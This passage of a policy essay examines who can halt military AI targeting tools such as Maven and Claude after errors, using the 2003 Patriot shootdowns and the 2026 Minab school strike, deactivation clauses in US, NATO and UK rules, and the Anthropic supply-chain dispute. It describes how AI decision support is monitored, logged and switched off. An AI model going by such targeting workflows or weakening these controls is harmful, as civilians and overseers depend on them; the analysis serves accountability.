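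On both accounts, the standby order held back the launchers but did not correct the cause of the error, because the software went on classifying tracks as before. It also gave a routine order a second meaning, which Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know or forgot under pressure. Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have spared the Tornado, but they would not have prevented the second shootdown, because the computer classified that target as a ballistic missile. Agreement between two batteries increased confidence but added little information, since both used the same kind of radar and software.

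Poor communication between units made it harder to learn from the first error. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (Douglas, 2003), an information paper from the Army's air-defence school, reports that Patriot sites in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about the anomalies they saw. A crew that had heard of false tracks elsewhere would have had a reason to doubt its own tracks, though no source shows that sharing the anomalies would have prevented the second shootdown.

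After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required the batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. This came close to a full suspension, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get permission. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

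By then, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units (18%) had hit friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. A pilot planning a flight might care more about the rate per sortie, but the rate per engagement is more relevant to a commander deciding whether to trust the next order to fire, and it was high enough to justify a strict restriction.

### What a broad suspension costs

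Patriot also shows why commanders hesitate to switch a system off. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot succeeded in eight of its nine engagements with ballistic missiles and probably succeeded in the ninth, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A full suspension after the Tornado was shot down would have saved White, but other people might have died if the suspension had come before some of those engagements. Hawley, despite his criticism, thinks highly automated defence is necessary against a mass missile attack because people cannot keep up.

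For targeting software, this is mainly a reason to choose carefully which functions to stop. Maven's map of friendly forces protects troops, and so may its detection of a launcher about to fire. Nominating a target for a strike days away gives no immediate protection. A commander can stop the nominations and keep the map if the software lets users switch them off separately. Otherwise the commander has to keep both or stop both, a choice the designers could have avoided. Leaving a faulty system running can also reduce protection. Trench Art describes how allied pilots caught by Patriot radars in Iraq manoeuvred to escape and dropped chaff, strips that confuse radar. The F-16 knocked out a battery that should have been defending troops.

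Another worry is that people working by hand will make more mistakes than the software did. The dated Pentagon figures suggest that people make fewer mistakes when recognising objects. However, the figures do not cover the rest of the work, such as comparing thousands of records, where software may well do better.

A small targeting cell that relies on Maven cannot produce as many targets by hand. If its commander suspends the software but expects as many targets as before, the work will be hurried and may contain more errors than the software made. So a suspension protects civilians only if the number of attacks falls too. The objection is that the force will also hit fewer real targets, and how much that matters depends on the war.

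The people who would do the manual work may also have lost their skills or their posts, and adding a human check does little if the human cannot perform it. Hawley describes operators who spend their time monitoring automation, lose proficiency and are slow to take back control in an emergency. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army changed Patriot's software and procedures after the war, but Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in a later test with inadequately trained crews.

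Staff cuts make this worse because they removed people who would know how to look for a school beside a base. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. About 200 people once worked on that mission, and former staff told ProPublica that roughly 90% of the mission was gone. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that the command later refilled a handful of posts.

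Regular practice without the software should help limit the loss of skill, but Hawley warns that simulators rarely reproduce the extreme situations where skill matters most. Targeting staff do have more time than a Patriot crew. Someone out of practice at reading satellite images can ask a colleague or spend an hour studying a building, which the crew could not do when a missile appeared to be seconds away. The loss of skill is therefore a stronger argument against switching off air defence than against freezing planned strikes. It is also a reason to keep enough trained analysts before a war starts.

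An enemy might also try to provoke a halt. It could paint a school's name on a depot, circulate old photographs of dead civilians, or plant false information to cause a real misidentification. No public account seems to describe an enemy doing this to stop targeting software, but a rule that suspends the whole system after a single allegation would give enemies a reason to try.

The staff can limit what the enemy gains by confirming the misidentification from their own imagery before halting anything beyond the attack in question. They can then halt attacks on the group of targets that shares the suspected fault, and widen the halt only if sampling finds errors elsewhere. In the invented queue, a successful trick would delay attacks on 370 targets by up to 31 hours and leave 628 open to attack. The trick would be hard to repeat soon, because the analysts would have updated the old records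 by then.

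## Who can order a halt

A commander who freezes 370 targets because one shed was misidentified is using a general power to direct the staff. No published American rule appears to name who must halt targeting software after a misidentification, or who may overrule a halt. Governments have instead published commitments that someone will be able to switch off their military AI.

### What the written commitments require

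The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. Under the last, "governable", it promised to build systems with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The principles apply to decision support as well as weapons. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* gave the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets.

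The 2019 draft of the principles, written by an advisory panel called the Defense Innovation Board, called for "human or automated" deactivation, but the final version omits those words. In Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre attributed most of the wording changes to lawyers. The omission probably matters little, because the draft did not name anyone who had to act either.

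NATO adopted a nearly identical principle in 2021, although it mentions deactivation only as one example of the steps that must be possible. The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, is weaker still. Under it, states "should" have safeguards, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration covers decision support but is not legally binding, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration. An army could meet the deactivation clause in all three texts by installing an off switch, without requiring anyone to use it.

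The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires that a system behaving outside acceptable bounds be "taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". That requirement does not specify who must withdraw the system. A separate table sets out who approves risky projects. The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers approve those with the gravest risks, while committees or the service concerned approve those with lesser risks. The same levels may apply to reviews after a halt. Each main organisation in the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, but the directive leaves the details of the job to later guidance. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an ideal end state, so units may not yet comply with all of it.

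The American, NATO and Political Declaration texts all tie deactivation to unintended behaviour, which might not include a stale record. When Maven displays a 2015 entry that calls the shed a repair workshop, the software is working as its designers intended. A vision model that labels buses as army lorries fits the wording much better. The British directive also requires a halt when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring. That could include the shed, if the ministry treats the database as part of the system.

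The British and NATO texts appear to remain in force. In 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence called the directive its principal policy framework for AI, and NATO lists its 2021 strategy and a 2024 revision as current. A June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, which Pulse Augur summarises, examines the practical difficulties of applying the British directive. Fifty-four states had endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and no later count seems to be public.

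The status of the American principle is less certain. The Pentagon's announcement of it is now in an online historical collection, with a warning that some information may be outdated. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, did not expressly revoke the principle in its January 2026 AI strategy. But it ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and Defense One interprets the strategy as treating "responsible AI" as one of the obstacles to remove.

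### Nine possible actors

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, because few such halts are on the public record.

| Who | What they can stop | How fast | Written authority | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or analyst | Their own approval of a label or target | Seconds | Duty under the law of war to hold off and report | Where a recommendation came from |
| Strike commander | An attack, and nominations within the unit | Minutes | The duty to cancel, and command authority | The same error in other units |
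| Theatre commander | Use of the software in one region | Hours | Command authority | Faults inside a model, and errors in other regions |
| Programme office | A model version or function, for every user | Hours to weeks | Control of the programme and its contracts | Individual targets and strikes |
| Network authorising official | All use on one network | Hours, if units are ready | Power to grant and withdraw authorisation | Whether the targets are right |
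| Defence minister | Use across the whole department | A day to order, perhaps months to complete | Authority over the department, and procurement law | Errors that staff do not report |
| Legislature | Funding, or permission to use the software | Months or years | Legislation and the budget | Classified strike records |
| Ally | Its own use, data and participation | Hours to days | National policy, such as JSP 936 | The other country's models and target folders |
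| Supplier | New versions and support, and sometimes access | Depends on the contract and the design | The contract | How the armed forces use the product |

Operators can act fastest but have the narrowest authority. In Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a Pentagon official places responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command. An operator who notices that a building has been misidentified therefore has good reason to reject it as a target. But no published rule lets that operator suspend the tool for colleagues, so someone at the next desk may approve another building from the same database a minute later.

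A theatre commander could order everyone in the region to stop using the AI tool, but attacks would slow. General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command during the 2025 strikes on Iran, said the command had built a system for attacking more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. A successor who halted it would give up a capability that the command advertises. The order also would not cover other commands, which may be using the same model or the same outdated records.

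The programme office can reach those other users. In March 2026, Maven became a programme of record, a status that brings long-term funding, and whoever manages it can withdraw a faulty model version everywhere if the software allows it. But the office depends on units to report errors and on suppliers to explain them. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that private ownership makes it hard for the military to inspect targeting algorithms. The office may also have a financial reason to hesitate. Under the January strategy, future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, so a halt would worsen the programme's figures.

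### Withdrawing permission to run

Before software runs on a Pentagon network, an official signs an Authorization to Operate, which accepts the security risk of running it there. In ordinary federal practice, that official can later add conditions or withdraw the authorisation, and if it is withdrawn the software has to come off the network. The official need not belong to the command that wants the targets, which makes this power attractive as an independent way to halt the software.

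The drawback is that the official mainly assesses whether the software is secure, and secure software can still display an eleven-year-old description of a shed. As an example of a security fault, the Brennan Center cites a 2025 Army warning that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and Anduril was a "black box" in which nobody could tell whether unauthorised users had access. The Army has apparently since reduced the problem. No public record seems to show a Pentagon official withdrawing authorisation because software misidentified a target. Withdrawal also stops the software's other functions unless the official can limit it to one.

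Officials are now under pressure to grant these authorisations faster. The Department of War lists them, together with testing and certification, among the "blockers" that staff must eliminate. It also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it wants networks to accept one another's authorisations quickly. That saves repeated paperwork, but if five networks relied on one official's authorisation, withdrawing it on the first might leave the software running on the other four until their own officials acted.

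### Ministers, legislatures and allies

A defence minister can overrule all of these officials and stop the software across the department, but usually learns of an error only after several layers of staff have judged it worth reporting. Carrying out the order also requires people who know everywhere the software runs, as the attempt to remove Claude would show.

Congress could forbid a use of AI or refuse to fund it, and bills that would extend the Pentagon's AI rules to targeting support are pending. The Brennan Center judges that Congress has so far done very little about military AI. Some Democrats pressed the Pentagon to explain whether AI had contributed to the Minab strike, but they cannot halt a system by asking questions. Even a law passed quickly would probably take effect after a war as short as the 38-day campaign against Iran had ended, so Congress is better placed to decide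 in advance who must order a halt than to order one itself.

Allies control only their own participation. Under JSP 936, Britain's responsible officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before British forces use it. If they lost confidence in an American model, Britain could stop using it and could presumably refuse to attack targets the model had nominated, but it could not make American forces do the same. NATO's review board for data and AI was developing a certification standard in 2024, but that does not give the board the power to halt any member's system.

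### The supplier and the Anthropic dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Neither restriction would have stopped Claude from helping a person choose targets.

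Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the restrictions more broadly than the court does. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court's account is better supported, because it rests on emails and sworn statements and the court lists it among the undisputed facts.

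When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let him exclude it from defence contracts. Michael's supporting memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

But evidence in the California case showed that once the military has a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The government dropped its claim about deployed models but argued that Anthropic could still tamper with a model before delivering it.

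Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, the company's leaders told officials to call in real time if they needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But a commander would have had good reason to object to waiting on the phone for a company's permission.

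Two courts then reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court held that one designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority did not require proof of malice and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also found no causal link between the company's public statements and the designation.

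In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Given that caution about procurement, the court seems unlikely to halt the use of a targeting tool.

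On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request. The September decision stands until the court rules otherwise.

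The government's concern about suppliers in general is serious, because if a company could switch off Maven during a missile attack, soldiers might die over a contract dispute. The appeals court's reasoning, however, could discourage useful safeguards. Suppose a supplier finds that its model labels snow-covered buses as army lorries. The ability to withdraw the model remotely would protect people near those buses, but the court accepted that kind of influence over a model as a security risk. Requiring suppliers to warn the programme office within hours would avoid most of this conflict, because the military would still decide whether to stop using the model.

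### Why Claude stayed in use over Iran

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hours later, Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations in its strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). The model was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that replacing it would take months.

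The president's order gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase the technology out, so Central Command was not disobeying him. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove it within 180 days, by 1 September. The campaign ended long before then. The California court blocked the orders on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. By 20 November the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Michael.

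Civilian agencies acted much faster than the Pentagon on the same presidential order. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude on the day of the order, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it four days later. They could probably move faster because office workers can write memos without a chatbot, while Central Command had built Claude into its wartime targeting work.

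Removing embedded software can take months, but a commander can leave it installed and, that same evening, forbid staff to use it to identify targets. The administration did not try this over Iran. It had no safety reason to, because the dispute was about contract terms and nobody had found that Claude had nominated the wrong buildings as targets. The episode still suggests that a force should know, before a war, where each model is installed and which tasks would stop without it. Otherwise the person who orders a halt cannot tell whether it will stop one function or the whole targeting cell.

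### A halt that nobody has to order

Everyone in the table may decide not to order a halt. This discretion is valuable when a missile launcher is about to fire, but it also lets each person wait for somebody else to act. The commanders and programme managers who have the most useful powers also lose speed or funding by using them.

In July 2026, Brian Hudson proposed a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus that would remove some of this discretion. A system would be suspended from comparable missions after credible evidence of grave civilian harm, even if nobody had yet found that a crime or a software fault had occurred. The military would also have to explain the system's role publicly. Hudson takes the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new versions once failures pass an agreed level.

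The comparison is loose because an error budget sets a numerical limit, while "grave" and "credible" do not, and because exceeding the budget stops new releases but leaves the existing service running. An error budget for Maven would therefore freeze the models at their current versions, which would prevent new faults but not fix the one behind the shed's misidentification. Even this freeze would conflict with the January strategy, under which the Pentagon wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release.

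False reports could keep the software suspended for much of a campaign. Suppose, with invented figures, that a command receives 12 reports of grave civilian harm during a 38-day campaign and that 3 are true. If every report suspends the software for a week, the suspensions add up to 84 days, more than twice the length of the campaign. Suppose instead that staff have a day to check each report, hold back similar targets during that day, and dismiss 8 of the 9 false ones. The other 4 reports each bring a week's suspension, counting the day of the check. If none of these periods overlap, the 8 days of checks and 28 days of suspension still total 36 days. Checking helps, but the rule is workable only if each suspension covers a small share of the targets.

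Journalists or families may be able to prove that a bomb hit a school, but secrecy means they can rarely prove that software proposed the target. The military has not disclosed the exact role of AI at Minab, for example. For outsiders to be able to trigger a suspension, proof of the harm alone would have to be enough. The military could then lift the suspension by showing that the system was not involved. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so presuming its involvement would usually be right.

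Someone must also judge whether the evidence is credible. If that person is the commander who approved the strike, the rule is discretionary again. An inspector outside the targeting chain, with access to classified folders, would be a better choice. The inspector would have a deadline of a day or two, because the rule could not wait for a full investigation. When Hudson wrote, more than four months after Minab, the Pentagon had published no final conclusion, and the campaign was long over. The public explanation could come in stages, because announcing that attacks on old workshops have stopped would show an enemy where to hide.

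"Comparable missions" is the hardest term to define. After the discovery at the shed, it could mean attacks on workshops, attacks based on records more than five years old, or all planned strikes in the country. In the invented queue, the second definition covers 400 of the 1,000 targets and includes the other bad records. The first might cover a handful of targets and miss nearly all the bad records. But the staff can choose the second definition only once they know that the record caused the error, and an automatic rule has to take effect before anyone is sure.

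The Patriot batteries of 2003 posed the same problem. A halt limited to supposed anti-radiation missiles would not have covered the second error, while a halt on every engagement would have exposed troops to real missiles. A broad halt is less dangerous for planned strikes, because most of the targets can wait.

A legislature could require the military to begin by suspending planned strikes on every target that shares a data source, model version or site type with the misidentified one. It could then let a named officer outside the strike command narrow the suspension in writing as the cause of the error becomes clearer. Forces could still attack a target that poses an immediate threat once a person has quickly checked it against fresh evidence.

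## Finding the cause: the investigation of the Minab school strike

An officer can safely narrow a halt only once someone knows what caused the error, and the evidence can disappear within minutes. When the staff learn that the shed is a furniture workshop, they will naturally want to correct its database entry. Unless someone copies the old entry first, the correction overwrites the information that the analysts, the software and the commander relied on. Copying it takes seconds and need not delay the correction.

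### What an investigator must secure

| Evidence | What it can show | How staff can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The database entry as it stood, its history, and notes in other tools | Whether the record was stale, who last reviewed it and who already knew | Correcting or deleting the entry |
| The model and software versions | Whether the same software repeats the mistake | Installing an update |
| Prompts and outputs | What a language model summarised, ranked or drafted | Clearing the logs, or keeping only a later rerun |
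| What each reviewer had on screen | Whether a warning, a low score or a recent image was in view | Saving only the final approval |
| The time of each step and approval | How long each person spent on the target | Relying on memory |

Updating a model is the easiest way to lose evidence by accident. Because the Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of their release, the version that helped to nominate a target in February may be gone by April. Even a saved copy of a language model may not reproduce what an officer read, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Investigators need the original answer, and the military may be the only one with a record of it, because Anthropic cannot see what military users type. The 1 September deadline for removing Claude also passed before the Pentagon had published any findings about Minab, and no official appears to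 have said whether investigators kept a working copy.

An approval log shows that someone clicked to approve a target, but an investigator also needs to know what evidence was available to that person. Suppose the log for the shed shows that an imagery analyst opened the folder, looked at a 2015 photograph and approved the target nine seconds later. The speed suggests automation bias but doesn't establish it, because even an hour with that photograph would not have revealed the sofas. If the folder also held a week-old photograph that the analyst never opened, haste or misplaced trust is the more likely cause. If it held nothing newer than 2015, the investigator should examine the work of the people who fill the folders.

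### Who investigates, and what they can decide

Several bodies can examine the same strike at once, and their powers differ.

| Track | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command investigation | What happened, and whether to recommend discipline or new procedures | The commander who orders it may have a stake in the answer |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Whether the force probably killed or injured civilians, and how many | It need not explain why |
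| Technical review | Whether data, a model or a display failed, and what to repair | It cannot settle whether people acted reasonably |
| Inspector general | Whether the department followed its own policy and the law | It recommends and cannot command |
| Legislature | Whether to demand evidence, hold hearings, or change law and funding | It depends on the department for classified records |

The command investigation of the Minab strike began in March. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's September investigation as carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that it was ordered by Admiral Cooper, who heads the command that carried out the attack. Three officials told Reuters that it was a "15-6", an Army administrative inquiry that can lead to discipline. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several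 months. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published the conclusions in late November.

Central Command's investigators can ask why the command believed the record, but the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database that held it. A separate intelligence review might explain why the record stayed wrong for so long. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed that review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

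A civilian-harm assessment determines only whether it is "more likely than not" that American forces harmed civilians, and staff can complete one without visiting the site or interviewing anyone, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). At Minab, whether American forces harmed civilians is now the easiest question to answer. Cooper told a House committee in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, though the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. An assessment could confirm the harm without showing staff which other targets were suspect.

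No technical review of Maven's part in the strike appears to be public. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon for information such a review would contain, namely whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Four months later, lawmakers were still demanding the findings of the Pentagon's investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

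### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Military Times cites, dates the wall between the school and the compound to some time between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images that Bloomberg examined show separate entrances by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. By 2026 the school had 403 pupils, a website and active social media accounts.

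An analyst noted these changes in 2019, in the separate tool that never fed the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying an earlier Los Angeles Times report, explains that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing weaknesses in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times over the years without changing its classification. The Pentagon's investigators were examining why, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

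NDTV and The Decoder both relay a New York Times report that the targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery, which, according to NDTV, did not show the school. But an image seven years old in February 2026 would date from about 2019, after the walls, the entrances and the pitch had all appeared. The image may have been older than reported or too coarse to show these features, or the staff may have seen them and not recognised a school. An investigator could settle this by opening the file. The answer matters because requiring recent images would solve the problem of an old picture but do little to help staff who could not recognise what a current one showed.

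Talks between the United States and Iran collapsed shortly before the war, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command gave high priority to the IRGC's naval arm. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other candidates, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing such lists, which used to take hours, took several minutes with Maven.

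The site then went through the usual human reviews. American targeting traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and officials said that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. A lawyer can correctly conclude that American forces may attack an IRGC naval facility, and a weapons specialist can correctly choose a missile for it, without either having to ask whether the site is still a naval facility.

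Vetting is meant to address that question, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it was inconceivable that a commander would skip it for the opening strikes of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting.

Reviewers also normally check planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The arrangement is weak because the comparison happens only if someone becomes suspicious, and a reviewer who sees only one picture may have no reason to be.

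On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Published death tolls run from just over 150 to 175:

- The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.
- ABC Color's November figures add up to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic.
- A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
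- Military Times gave at least 168 in March, citing UN and Iranian officials.
- Klare gave more than 170 in May, and Defense One (2026) gave 175 in March.

The later counts are mostly lower, probably because identifying the remains took months. The UN mission also found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) assesses its legality.

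Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, found that Iranian media were calling the building a girls' school from 1:47 that afternoon, more than two hours after the first missiles. It argued that American forces had a chance to reconsider before they struck the area again. Investigators could test that argument with a log showing when Central Command first saw those reports and what it did next.

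### The civilian-harm team

Nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials told Bloomberg this was because the team had shrunk from ten people to one and commanders had decided not to involve it in planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were never compulsory.

The team belonged to a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which the Pentagon set up in 2022 after its drone strike in Kabul and a New York Times series on civilian deaths. According to ProPublica, the programme's staff were meant to map where civilians were, update the no-strike list, assess reports of harm after an attack and feed the lessons into training. At Joint Special Operations Command, a three-person team took part in what its adviser called "comprehensive lookbacks" on errant strikes, and the commander used the findings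 to order changes. So the programme was meant both to prevent misidentification and to investigate it.

Before the cuts, the programme's central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, had also given basic training to 212 people outside its own teams, from combatant commands, intelligence agencies and elsewhere, according to The Intercept (2026). ProPublica cites critics who considered the programme redundant because the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and who feared that extra oversight would make commanders hesitate. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers nevertheless advised Hegseth to keep it, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration.

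The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the programme on 13 May. It covered the whole department and was not intended to explain the Minab strike. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports its main findings. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the Center. Meetings stopped, staff left or moved, and some funding ended, although nobody had formally decided the programme's future. The inspector general warned that the department might therefore not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, but Representative Adam Smith,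 the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe him.

The evaluation found that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm, The Intercept (2026) reports. The same week, Cooper dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have helped corroborate them. A former chief of harm assessments at the Center called the evaluation a "whitewash". Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office after the administration dismissed the previous inspector general. Those doubts matter less because the evaluation did not clear the department.

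Former staff told ProPublica that the programme could have made a difference in Iran, and maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg were less sure that a full team would have saved the school. At 20 minutes a target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours. Ten people could do that in three or four very long days, working about 33 hours each, while one person would need more than eight working weeks. The cuts therefore left the team unable to check the whole list in the time available, however skilled the remaining adviser was. They do not explain the decision to leave out that adviser, who could still have started with the sites in or closest to towns, including the one in Minab.

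### "Humans, not AI", or overreliance on AI

Albergotti published the case against blaming AI in the online outlet Semafor on 18 March. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists years in advance, and said these people had missed the changes at Minab or failed to enter them. The sources inferred much of this from normal practice. They reasoned that the site would have been on a list that Central Command had maintained for decades, and that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets.

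He went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The point about the internet search is good, but the claim about imagery looks weaker since the Vals test, in which Claude usually marked the school as a target.

Bloomberg's sources in September, including officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, described a "cascade of preventable failures". One failure, they said, was that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies, though it is not clear why.

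Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts supported the first point, saying that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. They added that users often form their own understanding of what a tool does, which may differ from the contract.

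All the accounts start from an outdated record that people had failed to correct, but they disagree about whether the software made the error harder to catch. Maven may have worked as designed, as Palantir says, while staff trusted it to do something else, as Bloomberg's sources say. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports a similar view from former officials, who think the systems largely performed as programmed and the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

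Central Command's description of how it divides work between AI and analysts makes this failure easier to understand. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports a spokesman's statement in March that AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. That division works if the analysts know that verification is entirely their job. If they wrongly believe the software has already looked for outdated records, the check is not done.

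CNN's report of alerts in the target-development software makes the cause harder to determine. Staff may have grown used to such warnings in that software and taken their absence in Maven as reassurance. Or commanders in a hurry may have dismissed plainly visible warnings, in which case nobody was relying on Maven to provide them. Investigators could tell which happened from the two systems' logs, if they preserved them.

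Investigators could also run the February version of Maven on the February data to see how the Minab site reached the first-day list. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select targets by itself, while Bloomberg's sources say the site was among its recommendations. If an officer's instruction to hit IRGC naval sites would have put the site on the list anyway, Maven mainly made the process faster. But Maven influenced which building American forces hit while the children were in class if its ranking moved the site from the fourth day to the first.

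Investigators could use training slides, messages and interviews to find out where the expectation about stale records came from. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them inside Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running. Investigators could ask them what they told users. The remedy would depend on whether the expectation began with a sales demonstration or arose informally among staff.

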